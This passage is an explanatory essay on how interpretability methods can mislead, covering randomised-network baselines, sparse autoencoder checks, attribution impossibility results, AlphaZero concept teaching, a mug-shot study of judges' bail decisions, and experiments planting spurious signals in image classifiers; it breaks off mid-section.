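### Why correcting for multiple comparisons is not enough

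In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. Parts of the salmon's brain appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis divides the brain into many small volumes and tests each one separately. With a 5% threshold, 10,000 volumes without any signal will produce about 500 false alarms. Researchers can avoid most of these by correcting for multiple comparisons, for example by dividing the threshold by the number of tests.

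Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability research has a similar problem with a deeper cause. They gave the language model BERT random weights, ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it, and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several principal components of these averages correlated with whether the review was positive or negative. A simple probe also predicted the sentiment better than chance on sentences it had not seen in training.

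Suppose one unit of the random network outputs 0.7 for "wonderful" and −0.2 for "dreadful". These numbers are arbitrary, but if they stay roughly the same from one review to the next, the unit's average for a review depends on which words the review contains. Positive reviews contain "wonderful" more often, so the average is related to sentiment. A probe can combine hundreds of such units to guess a review's sentiment fairly well.

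The correlation is real, so it would appear again in new reviews, and a larger sample would make it more statistically significant. Correcting for multiple comparisons removes coincidences, so it would not remove this correlation. The error is comparing the result with random guessing. To learn whether training produced the pattern, a researcher has to compare the trained network with untrained ones.

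### How to run a randomised-network test

Méloux and colleagues turn this comparison into a formal test. The researcher first applies the method to the trained network and records a score, T_obs. Then the researcher makes B copies of the network with new random weights, applies the same method to each copy, and counts how many of their scores are at least as high as T_obs. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random scores ≥ T_obs) / (B + 1)

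Adding 1 to both parts keeps the rate of false alarms at or below the chosen threshold, and prevents a p-value of zero.

In an invented example, a sentiment probe on a trained network correctly classifies 78% of 1,000 held-out sentences. Guessing would give 50%, with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the result is nearly 18 standard errors above chance. The researcher then trains new probes on 19 copies of the network with random weights. Their accuracies range from 66% to 76% and average 71%. None reaches 78%, so p = 1/20 = 0.05. Measured against the copies' average instead of chance, the apparent effect of training falls from 28 points to 7. If two of the copies had reached 78%, p would have been 3/20 = 0.15, and the researcher could not have ruled out that the probe relied only on the words of the input.

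Méloux and colleagues ran the test on three real probing tasks, with 20 random networks for each. For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was significantly better than the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were significantly better. The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a small Pythia model. For this task, they kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings already held some geographical information, and the final trained layers significantly outperformed the random ones. Randomising the embeddings too would have tested what the whole model had learned, rather than what the later layers added.

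The sentiment result doesn't rule out that BERT had learned something about sentiment. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the trained network had to beat all 20 to reach the 5% level. Its advantage over them also grew in the later layers, and might have been significant with more random networks.

Passing this test is a minimum requirement, which Méloux and colleagues call a very low bar. The test rules out results that an untrained network would also give, but it doesn't show that the model uses the information or that the pattern holds in the world.

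### Known features in artificial data

Researchers can also test a method on data they have built from known parts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) defined 3,200 features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space. They generated each artificial activation by adding together about 20 of these features. They then trained four designs of sparse autoencoder, setting each to the correct total number of features and the correct number active per example.

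When all the features were equally common, the TopK design (the one used by Gao and colleagues) recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none (one found 3 of the 3,200), although their reconstructions accounted for about 67% of the variance in the data. When some features were much more common than others, as happens in real models, TopK recovered 43% and the other designs recovered between 7% and 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations well while missing most of the features that produced them, and it is most likely to miss the rare ones.

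Korznikov and colleagues then tested autoencoders on Gemma 2, a real language model whose true features nobody knows. They compared normal autoencoders with ones whose feature directions had to stay close to their random starting points. The restricted versions did about as well on three common measures: 0.87 against 0.90 for the accuracy of feature descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts in the model.

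Each direction kept "close" could still turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves plenty of room for learning. Autoencoders with completely frozen directions make a cleaner comparison, and their results differed by measure. On editing, they scored between 0.57 and 0.62, clearly below the 0.72 to 0.74 of trained autoencoders. On a probe that used only the single best feature, they matched the trained score of 0.70 at one setting. With more than 70,000 random features to choose from, some will line up with almost any concept. The study therefore weakens single-feature probing as evidence for learned features more than it weakens editing.

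### A model that predicts orbits without Newton's law

Tests on random networks and artificial data show when a method reports too much or misses too much. A trained model of a well-understood subject allows a different check, which is whether the model has learned what science already knows. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses. Anyone who knows a planet's ellipse and how fast it travels along it can predict its position without any idea of gravity. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force between two masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r:

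F = G·m₁·m₂ / r²

The same law also covers tides and falling objects.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) repeated this history with a foundation model in place of the physicist. (A foundation model is a large model trained once on broad data and then adapted to many tasks.) They wanted to know whether a foundation model of orbits had learned Newton's law or something closer to Kepler's ellipses. They could not tell from accurate predictions, because both give accurate orbits.

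Their method, the inductive bias probe, gives the model a few examples of a new task and tests how it extrapolates. For example, the researchers might provide the force on a planet at a few positions and ask for the force elsewhere. A few examples fit many possible answers, so the model's answers depend on the regularities it has already learned. A model that had learned Newton's law should extrapolate towards the correct forces.

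The orbit model predicted orbits very accurately, but gravitational forces did not emerge in its internal representations, according to the summary in *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up by another team. This held even when the network was the size of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and was trained on 20 billion tokens. Vafa and colleagues found something similar in models of the board game Othello, which tended to extrapolate based on which moves were legal next. Two different boards can allow the same moves, so the legal moves carry less information than the position itself. Vafa and colleagues also report that models with better results on these probes did better when adapted to tasks that depend on the underlying laws.

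This case is discouraging for anyone who hopes to discover a law by interpreting an accurate model, because a faithful interpretation of this model would not have revealed Newton's law to someone who didn't already know it. But the result may not apply to every network. *From Kepler to Newton* treats the cause of the failure as an open question, and its subtitle points to inductive biases, the tendencies that steer a network towards some solutions over others. If these are the cause, a network with different biases might learn the forces from the same orbits.

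### Models of single cells

In cell biology, the known answers are many facts about which genes work together and which control others, rather than a single law. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, used these facts to test Geneformer and scGPT, two models each trained on the gene activity of about 30 million cells. Kendiukhov trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of both models and obtained 82,525 features from Geneformer and 24,527 from scGPT.

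For each feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes that activated it most and checked whether they overlapped with known gene groups in five biological databases more than chance would predict. Between 29% and 59% of features matched a group, depending on the model and layer. An experiment on Geneformer supported some of these labels. When Kendiukhov turned off 50 features one at a time, the predictions for genes in the labelled group typically changed 2.36 times as much as those for other genes. The same experiment on scGPT gave a ratio of 0.98, which means almost no preference for the labelled group, but this result is hard to interpret because the experiment had to use one placeholder value for every gene's activity.

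A harder test was whether Geneformer had learned regulation, meaning which genes control which. Biologists can use a technique called CRISPRi to turn down a chosen gene and measure what happens to the rest. Kendiukhov gave Geneformer data from cells treated this way, for 100 genes. In 92 cases at least one of the model's features changed, so its features reflected some difference in the cells. The test included 48 transcription factors, which are proteins that switch other genes on or off. The features that changed matched the genes a factor is known to control in only 3 of those 48 cases, or 6%. Kendiukhov had set a target of at least 30%.

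The autoencoders had been trained on only one type of cell, which might have been the problem. After Kendiukhov trained new ones on several tissues, the best layer gave 5 matches out of 48. Five factors had gained a match and three had lost theirs, which looks more like chance than improvement. The true rate could be somewhat higher, because some responses may involve real targets missing from the database of known ones.

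A second preprint, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026), examined how features influence one another. Turning off a feature in an early layer and recording the changes in later ones produced 96,892 strong links. Some matched known biology. In Geneformer, for example, a feature for DNA damage influenced features for the control of cell division, and real cells stop dividing when their DNA is damaged. About 53% of the links between labelled features in each model joined two features that shared a label. With Geneformer autoencoders trained on several tissues, the share rose to 69%, and it hardly depended on which cells the model was processing. The apparent biological order was therefore partly a product of the autoencoder.

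The preprint also lists 29,864 links between processes that the databases do not connect, as candidates for new biology. To test how reliable such links are, Kendiukhov derived predictions for 282,250 pairs of genes and compared them with the CRISPRi experiments. The predicted direction of change was correct for 56.4% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. The correlation between the predicted and measured sizes of the effects was 0.038. With so many pairs, this far exceeds the usual thresholds for statistical significance, but it is too weak to be useful. Of the 599 silenced genes, 36 (6%) had predicted targets that responded unusually often, and about 5% would be expected to by chance.

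Agreement between models did not help much either. The two models shared 10.6 times as many links between processes as chance would predict, yet predictions based on the shared links had the right direction in only 57.3% of cases. Both models had learned from data on cells that had not been experimentally altered. Such data mainly show co-expression, the tendency of genes to be active together. If gene C, a confounder, switches on both A and B, then A and B rise and fall together, but silencing A does not affect B. Two models trained on this kind of data can make the same mistake, much as several models agreed about asthma in the pneumonia data.

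Kendiukhov concludes that the models represent co-expression rather than regulation. The evidence fits this explanation but doesn't exclude others. The analysis moved from features to genes by pairing the top genes of one feature with those of another, and this crude step may have lost information in the model. Both preprints have a single author, and the gene-silencing data come from one line of cancer cells. Still, judging the models only by how sensible their features looked would have led to greatly overestimating how well they predict experiments.

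### Identifiability

Kendiukhov could check the models against experiments. When no such check is available, a researcher has to rely on the evidence from the model, and needs the explanation to be identifiable. Statisticians define this property precisely. A statistical model is a family of probability distributions P_θ, one for each possible value of an unknown θ. It is identifiable if

θ ≠ θ′ ⟹ P_θ ≠ P_θ′

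An unknown θ is identifiable if different values of θ always predict different data. Suppose θ is a pair of numbers (a, b), and each measurement gives a + b with some noise. The pairs (1, 4) and (2, 3) then predict the same data, so no number of measurements can distinguish them. The sum is identifiable, but a and b individually are not.

Méloux and colleagues apply this idea to explanations of neural networks. On their account, a researcher should specify a set of questions about the network, such as "what would the output be if this unit were zero?", a set E of permitted explanations, and a measure D of how far an explanation's answer is from the network's. The expected error of an explanation e is

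L(e) = E_q[D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)]

where the average runs over the questions q. The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation in E has the lowest error, apart from differences that the researcher has agreed to ignore. They argue that the most common interpretability tasks fail this condition, and that this explains why methods find patterns in random networks and why small changes in procedure lead to different explanations.

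One cause is underspecification, where several explanations fit all the observations. In the earlier distillation example, the formulas 2x₂ and x₁·x₂ both fit because x₁ was 2 in every sample. New observations can solve this problem if the explanations predict different values for them.

Another cause is overdetermination, where a network contains several mechanisms that are each sufficient to produce the behaviour. For example, two units might both copy a positive input x, with the network outputting the larger of the two values. Removing either unit changes nothing, so a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. A researcher who looks for the smallest part that reproduces the output will find two equally good answers, and collecting more data will not help choose between them, because both mechanisms are present. Interventions still show unambiguously how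 much the output changes when a researcher removes a particular part, but this measurement does not establish that the network produces the behaviour there.

### What attribution scores cannot settle

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives a mathematical proof of underspecification in attribution. The theorem covers methods, such as integrated gradients, that have the completeness property and are linear, meaning that the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores. It also assumes that the set of possible models includes functions with many bends.

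The theorem states that, for any attribution scores and any behaviour of the model as one feature varies near the given input, some model in the set has both. The scores alone therefore carry no information about the local behaviour, and a test that relies only on them can do no better than random guessing.

Integrated gradients can give a variable the same score in two models that respond in opposite directions to a small change in it. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is x = 2. The first model is f(x) = x/2. The second rises from 0 at x = 0 to 2 at x = 1, then falls to 1 at x = 2. Both go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so x gets a score of 1 in both. But a small increase in x raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. If x were a patient's dose of a drug and the output a predicted benefit, the first model would predict more benefit from a slightly higher dose,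 and the second would predict less.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such models exist, but not how often training produces them. In this example, a researcher can easily avoid the problem by running the model at x = 2.1. The proof limits what anyone can infer from scores alone, but a researcher who can query the model has other evidence.

Two other papers reach similar conclusions from different assumptions. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) points out that the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues relies on complicated functions, and proves that standard attribution also fails for very simple ones if they contain a single group of correlated features. Its partial solution is to score groups of features instead of individual ones.

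*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that a ranking of strongly correlated features cannot be both faithful and stable unless it leaves them unranked. For example, if two blood tests carry almost the same information, two equally accurate models may rely on different tests. A faithful ranking must then put a different test first for each model, while a stable ranking must stay the same for both. The proof is four lines long, and a computer has checked it. The practical danger for scientists is that a "most important gene" may change places with a correlated gene when someone retrains the model.

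### Counting the explanations of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) determined how many explanations can fit one network when researchers use its internal activations as well as its outputs. They used networks small enough to search almost completely. Their subject was mechanistic interpretability, which tries to recover the algorithm a network carries out and where in the network each step happens.

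Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of three units each, trained to compute XOR. XOR outputs 1 if exactly one of its inputs, A and B, is 1, and 0 otherwise. There are several ways to compute it from simpler steps. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check for "A without B" and "B without A", and output 1 if either is true.

In the first search, the researchers looked for circuits, which are parts of the network that work on their own. They tried every possible circuit and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. Then they looked for ways to read the units in each circuit as logical steps, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with the units' activations. Each circuit had 535.8 valid readings on average, or 45,543 in total across all 85.

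In the second search, the researchers worked in the opposite direction, starting with the two algorithms above and looking for units in the network that could represent their intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed a step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network's activations, and checked whether the two outputs still agreed. They found 159 matches with perfect agreement, including some for each algorithm. By this strict standard, the same network carries out both algorithms.

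Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 in networks that had any. No network had exactly one reading. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number of readings, probably because less of the network was left over for each task. The search still found 3,209 valid circuits in part of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

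These totals overstate how much the explanations disagree, because the study counts two explanations as incompatible even if they place the same algorithm in different units, and many readers would care only about the algorithm. But the two XOR algorithms do disagree. It's also unclear how far the result applies to large language models, which have a different structure and learn many tasks at once. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should demonstrate it.

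### Mappings that are too flexible

To search for an algorithm in a network, researchers use a mapping, a rule that converts the network's activations into the steps of the algorithm. They usually allow only linear mappings. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any neural network can be matched to any algorithm if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex. Without a limit on the mapping's complexity, a perfect match therefore provides no information about the network.

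Suppose, as an extreme case, that a layer still contains both inputs A and B in scrambled form. A sufficiently powerful mapping can unscramble them and compute "A or B" itself, so that the researcher credits the network with a step that the mapping performed.

Restricting the mapping to linear functions avoids this, but assumes that networks store information linearly, which may be false. Without this assumption, Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a mapping may be. In practice, researchers can test the same kind of mapping on an untrained network with random weights. If the algorithm can be mapped onto that network just as well as onto the trained one, the mapping is clearly too powerful.

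### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Some researchers accept that several explanations may fit, and ask only that an explanation predict what the network will do and help people change it. Physicists similarly use whichever of the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics is convenient, since the two describe motion in different terms but make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues discuss this pragmatic view in the circuit study and adopt it in the dead salmon paper, where they argue that people can choose freely what they want an explanation to do, but that how well it does this is then an empirical question. They also want researchers to report the full range of explanations that fit, as clinical trials report confidence intervals.

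The pragmatic view works well for someone who wants to control a model and has tested the explanation under the conditions that matter. Outside those conditions, two explanations that agreed on every test can lead to different predictions.

It is less helpful to someone who wants a finding about the world. Suppose the XOR network had learned from data on cells that respond to either of two hormones, but not to both together. With one algorithm as a guide, a biologist would look for a molecule that detects when both hormones are present. With the other, the biologist would look for two molecules, each detecting one hormone in the absence of the other. Both algorithms predict the network's output perfectly, so the biologist would have to study the cells to find out which molecules exist.

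## Experiments in which people learn a pattern from a model

A pattern is of little use to science until people can understand it and apply it to new cases, but researchers can test an interpretability method against a known answer without asking anyone to learn from the result. Two experiments measured what people learned from a network's patterns. In one, chess grandmasters studied positions that illustrate ideas from a program that plays better than they do. In the other, members of the public worked out what a network had learned from mugshots.

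### Finding chess concepts in AlphaZero

Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself. It combines a network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a tree search, which tries out sequences of moves. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) used probes to show that the network's activations contain many concepts familiar to human players. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that the program uses and people don't, so they had no labels to train a probe on.

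They represent a concept as a direction in the network's activations and take their examples from the search. In any position, the search produces a line of play that AlphaZero prefers and others that it rates lower. If a concept explains the preference, there should be more of it along the preferred line. For each candidate, the researchers solve this problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t ≤ T

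Here v is the concept vector, z⁺ₜ is the list of activations after t moves of the preferred line, z⁻ₜ is the same for a rejected line, and T is the length of the line. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, and minimising it sets most of them to zero. The problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. A vector of zeros would satisfy every condition as written, so a working version needs a minimum gap between the two sides of each condition.

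Suppose a layer has two units and the required gap is 1. After one move, the activations are (3, 1) on the preferred line and (1, 1) on the rejected one. After two moves, they are (4, 2) and (2, 3). The vector (0.5, 0) gives the preferred line 1.5 and the rejected line 0.5 after one move, then 2 and 1 after two. The gap is 1 both times, and no vector with a smaller sum achieves this. This concept depends only on the first unit. In practice, the researchers add rejected lines that branch off at later moves, so fewer vectors fit. They also reverse the inequality to find concepts that the preferred line avoids, such as losing a piece.

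An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), tested the procedure on concepts that people had already labelled. Pushing the network's activations along a good concept vector made AlphaZero solve more puzzles involving that concept. This is evidence that the network uses such vectors, although the intervention covered only the labelled concepts.

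### Teachability and novelty

The procedure produces many vectors, including some for ideas that every strong player knows and others that apply to a single position. Schut and colleagues first limited the search to positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. They then kept only concepts that were teachable and novel.

A concept is teachable if a student trained on some examples of it does better on other examples. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, saved during training, that played chess competently but chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. The researchers trained the student to imitate the final version on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage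 removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

Students learned a concept faster from examples of it than from random positions. But the students trained on those examples also improved more on random positions than students trained on random positions did. Some of their gain may therefore have been in general playing strength, so teachability is weaker evidence of a distinct concept than the first result suggests.

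To measure novelty, the researchers ran 17,184 positions from grandmaster games and the same number from AlphaZero's games through the network. From each set of activations they extracted the k main directions, and they checked how well each set of directions could reconstruct the concept vector:

novelty = min_β ‖v − Σ βᵢhᵢ‖² − min_γ ‖v − Σ γᵢaᵢ‖²

The hᵢ are the directions from human games, the aᵢ are those from AlphaZero's games, and β and γ are the best-fitting weights. Suppose the human directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), AlphaZero's are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the concept is (0.6, 0, 0.8). The human directions can't reproduce the last entry, which leaves an error of 0.8² = 0.64. AlphaZero's directions reproduce the concept exactly, so the novelty score is 0.64 − 0 = 0.64. The researchers kept a concept only if its novelty score was positive for every k they tried, which removed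 another 27.1%. Fewer than two in 100 candidates passed both filters.

The novelty score compares games, which are an imperfect record of what players know. A plan that grandmasters understand but rarely get to play could count as novel. The score is also biased toward AlphaZero's directions, because the concept vectors come from positions in AlphaZero's own games. A positive score is therefore better evidence that a concept is unusual in human play than that human players don't know it.

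### What the grandmasters learned

Four grandmasters took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four concepts in three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. They first chose a move in every puzzle, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines of play, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them or told them which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

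| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The last entry is probably a misprint for 7 of 16, which fits both the stated gain of 6 percentage points and the 44% in the 2023 version. If so, the players' combined score rose from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52.

All four participants improved, but if improving and getting worse were equally likely, all four would improve by chance one time in 16. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That standard error looks too small, because even the most uniform set of changes that fits those counts gives about 0.3. With an error of 0.3, a gain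 of 0.85 would still be distinguishable from zero, but less securely. The results for the 13 concepts also aren't independent, because they come from only four people. Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would need a larger one.

A larger sample alone would not show that the players had learned these particular concepts. By the third phase, they had seen a dozen or more of AlphaZero's solutions and knew that the right answer was often strange. A player might score higher on any puzzle of this kind just by looking for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that players at this level always look for non-obvious ideas and so are less open to priming.

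A control condition could help show whether the players learned the concept. The three phases and the difficulty of the puzzles would stay the same, but in the second phase the players would study AlphaZero's solutions to positions that don't illustrate the concept being tested. The researchers used this kind of comparison for the student network. Because so few grandmasters are available, each could serve as their own control. One player would study concept A and another would study concept B, and both would take the final test on A and B. Players who learned the concept they studied should improve more on it than on the other. Swapping the first and last sets of puzzles between players would also help, because with only four puzzles per concept in each phase, one set can easily be harder than the other.

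### Does a correct move show understanding?

In one of the puzzles, White can develop a bishop directly to e3, and a grandmaster did so. AlphaZero first makes a seemingly pointless detour to g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreats the bishop to e3. The pawn advance weakens Black's king, and in one continuation this makes it worthwhile for White to give up the queen. After seeing the solution, the grandmaster called the move "clever" and explained how the weakness helped White. This player solved none of the four puzzles on the concept before studying it and two of four afterwards. The comment is better evidence of understanding than the score because it includes the reason for the move.

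The score can overstate or understate what a player understood. One player chose the same pawn move as AlphaZero in the first phase but missed the queen manoeuvre that was supposed to follow it, and in the third phase chose a different move from AlphaZero's on a puzzle for the same concept. In the 2023 version, Schut and colleagues report that players in the final phase often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but played something else, which counted as wrong.

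It is also hard to say what there was to understand. The researchers describe the bishop concept as using tactical threats to gain strategic and defensive advantages, but admit that it isn't clear exactly what the example positions have in common. They also linked the vector to labelled concepts and found connections to gaining space and recapturing pieces. But a grandmaster could learn to recognise such positions without anyone being able to state the rule, much as people recognise a composer's style. This is real learning, but it doesn't produce a finding that someone else can read and test.

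### A network that predicts judges from mug shots

Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, wanted a pattern that people could put into words. They studied hearings in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, where a judge decides whether a newly arrested person waits for trial in jail or at home. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the person will flee or be arrested again. Judges jailed about 23% of defendants.

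The researchers trained a network to predict the decision from the mug shot alone. They trained a second model on the charge, criminal record, age and gender, and combined the two. On 9,604 held-out cases, the combined model had an AUROC of 0.780 and the mug-shot network had 0.625. Since 0.5 is chance, the face accounts for (0.625 − 0.5)/(0.780 − 0.5), or 44.6%, of the predictive signal. R², the share of the variation in an outcome that a model explains, was 0.03 for the mug-shot network, which is 27.3% of the combined model's 0.11.

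The claim that the face accounts for up to half of the predictable variation is based on these two ratios. But the face explains only about 3% of the total variation in the decisions. Part of its share also overlaps with the other model, because a photograph reveals gender and, roughly, age, which that model uses too. Still, the detention rate was 20.4 percentage points higher among the quarter of defendants with the highest predictions from the face than among the quarter with the lowest. The difference between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes was 4.8 points. The network predicts judges' decisions, and nothing in the study implies that a face reveals who will commit a crime.

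Ludwig and Mullainathan tested whether the network had rediscovered something familiar, such as a preference for attractive people. They had people rate the photographs for skin tone and for four traits from earlier psychology research: attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness. They also paid people to guess which of two defendants of the same gender and race and similar age the judge had jailed, reasoning that guesses would draw on any cue people notice, even one they can't describe. The guesses were right 51.4% of the time. Demographics, ratings and guesses together explained 22.3% of the variation in the network's predictions, and gender alone explained 19.5%. Adjusting for all of them only slightly weakened the link between the predictions and the judges' decisions. A 10-point rise in predicted risk went with a 7.0-point rise in detention before the adjustment and a 6.2-point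 rise after it.

### Naming the difference

A heat map would not have shown people what the network was responding to, or whether, say, a wider jaw raises or lowers the prediction. When the researchers made one for a network that predicts age, it highlighted nearly the whole face.

The researchers used pairs of artificial faces because two real photographs differ in many irrelevant ways, while a generated pair differs mainly in features that change the predicted risk of detention. To make the faces, they trained a generative adversarial network, which consists of a generator that produces images and a classifier trained to distinguish them from real ones. Training the two against each other teaches the generator to turn lists of numbers into realistic mug shots. The researchers then changed one such list step by step in the direction that raised or lowered the predicted risk. Changing the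 pixels directly would also have altered the prediction, but the result would no longer have looked like a face.

The researchers first tried the method on age, where they knew the answer. Without being told what distinguished the images, participants learned to pick the older face 97.8% of the time, and 81.5% of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour. Then 54 people were shown pairs of faces that differed in predicted detention risk. They guessed which person the judge would jail and learned after each guess whether they were right. Their accuracy began close to chance and reached 67% after 30 pairs.

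At the end, the participants wrote down what they thought the difference was. Three research assistants who didn't know the study's results sorted the answers into categories. Nearly 40% of participants had named how well-groomed the person looked. The researchers deliberately had other people interpret the faces, because if they had done it themselves, no one could have told whether the idea came from the network or from the researchers' own imagination.

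To find a second trait, Ludwig and Mullainathan trained a new network on pairs of jailed and released defendants with matching levels of grooming, so that the network could not use grooming to tell them apart. Another 52 people looked at faces generated with this network and named a wide, round or puffy face as the trait, which the researchers call "heavy-faced". Judges released defendants more often if they were well-groomed, and also if they were heavy-faced.

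### Testing the names

To test whether the impression people shared of artificial faces also held for real ones, the researchers asked 343 other people to rate more than 32,000 real mug shots for grooming on a nine-point scale. On the held-out photographs, the network's predicted risk fell by 1.74 points for each standard deviation increase in grooming. Judges also detained well-groomed defendants less often, with a detention rate 5.5 points lower in the best-groomed quarter than in the worst-groomed. Detention rates differed by 7 points between the quarters with the heaviest and least heavy faces.

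Grooming alone explains only 2.5% of the variation in the network's predictions. Together with the demographics, ratings and guesses, it explains 23.6%, so more than three quarters was still unexplained when the search for the second trait began. These variables account for more of what the network learned than the percentages suggest, because some of the unexplained variation is prediction error, which no trait could explain, and because the grooming ratings are noisy. Two people's ratings of the same photograph have a correlation of just 0.14. Averaging about 11 ratings per photograph removes much of the noise, and a standard correction for the rest would raise the 2.5% to about 4%. Ludwig and Mullainathan report that each of the two traits explains far more than any other variable except gender, but a large part of what the network learned is still unidentified.

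To avoid fooling themselves over years of analysis, they also set aside 19,009 cases before starting, including every usable case from the last six months of the data. They didn't use these cases until the journal had accepted the article. The main results were similar in them, including those for both traits. This is a stronger safeguard than an ordinary held-out set, which researchers may consult many times while choosing between models. But all the cases came from one county, so this test isn't external validation.

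To check whether the traits were new to specialists, the researchers asked staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society, who did not recognise the signal that the network had found. This tests novelty more directly than comparing games does. But both groups work for the defence, and judges or prosecutors might have recognised the signal.

### What causes the decisions?

Ludwig and Mullainathan acknowledge that their study doesn't establish that judges jail people because of how they look. Judges hear the police account of the arrest, which isn't in the data. Someone arrested drunk after a fight may look dishevelled in the mug shot and also have a damaging police report. The circumstances of the arrest would then be a confounder, and changing the defendant's appearance wouldn't affect the judge's decision.

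Some of the evidence suggests that looking well groomed or heavy-faced affects judges' decisions. Neither trait appears to be a stand-in for drug use, mental illness or poverty. In a laboratory experiment, participants played the judge and saw criminal records alongside mug shots that the researchers had randomly altered to look more or less groomed, or more or less heavy-faced. They were more likely to jail the less groomed and less heavy-faced versions. Random assignment rules out confounding in this experiment, but the participants weren't judges and their decisions were hypothetical. A direct test might randomly offer some defendants a shower, a razor and clean clothes before their hearings.

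Ludwig and Mullainathan also tested whether the risk of rearrest justifies judges' apparent reliance on the face. To justify it, the slope relating the network's predictions to rearrest would have to be 1.14, but among released defendants it was 0.61. Nobody can observe rearrest among people in jail, but the slope for them would have to be nearly five times as steep to make up the difference. The researchers tentatively conclude that the judges are making a mistake.

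### Learning with and without words

The two studies use different standards for successful learning. The grandmasters had to choose good moves in new positions, whether or not they could explain them. People can learn a concept that has no name this way, but nobody can say exactly what they learned or look for it outside the puzzles. In the judges' study, participants had to produce a name that strangers could use to rate new photographs. Other researchers can now measure grooming in another county or study whether it affects police officers too. However, this method can only find traits people already have words for, as Ludwig and Mullainathan acknowledge.

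Researchers could apply a test from each study to the other. If the chess concepts can be put into words, a second group of players could use the descriptions to sort unfamiliar positions, as the raters used the word "well-groomed". If people learned the network's pattern from the artificial faces, they should then score above 51.4% on real mug shots.

Both studies taught people only patterns that the network had learned, so neither measures how readily people would accept a false one. A suitable comparison for the faces would be pairs generated with a network trained on shuffled decisions, which can't have learned anything about judges. Some people might name grooming there too, because stubble and untidy hair are easy to notice and describe. The figure of nearly 40% would mean more if it were well above the share who named grooming in that comparison.

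## Experiments on whether people notice a false pattern

Researchers can measure how readily people accept a false pattern by planting one in a model, explaining the model to people, and asking whether they would trust it. They can also give people advice that is sometimes wrong and count how often they follow it. Accepting a model's output when it is wrong is usually called overreliance. In the experiments described here, explanations did little to help people detect errors, although they are supposed to reduce overreliance by making a model's mistakes visible. Some explanations made people more confident or more willing to accept advice.

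### Planting a signal in a model

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained models to use shortcuts that the researchers had chosen. One task was to sort X-rays of children's hands into five stages of development. The researchers pasted a hospital tag, "MGH", onto the training images of one stage, pre-puberty, so that a model could recognise the stage from the tag rather than the bones. In other versions, they used vertical stripes or a blurred background instead of the tag. They repeated the experiment with X-rays of arthritic knees and photographs of dogs.

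They then checked that each model really used its signal. They took images that the model did not assign to the chosen class j, added the signal, and calculated

spurious score = P(prediction is j with the signal | prediction was not j without it)

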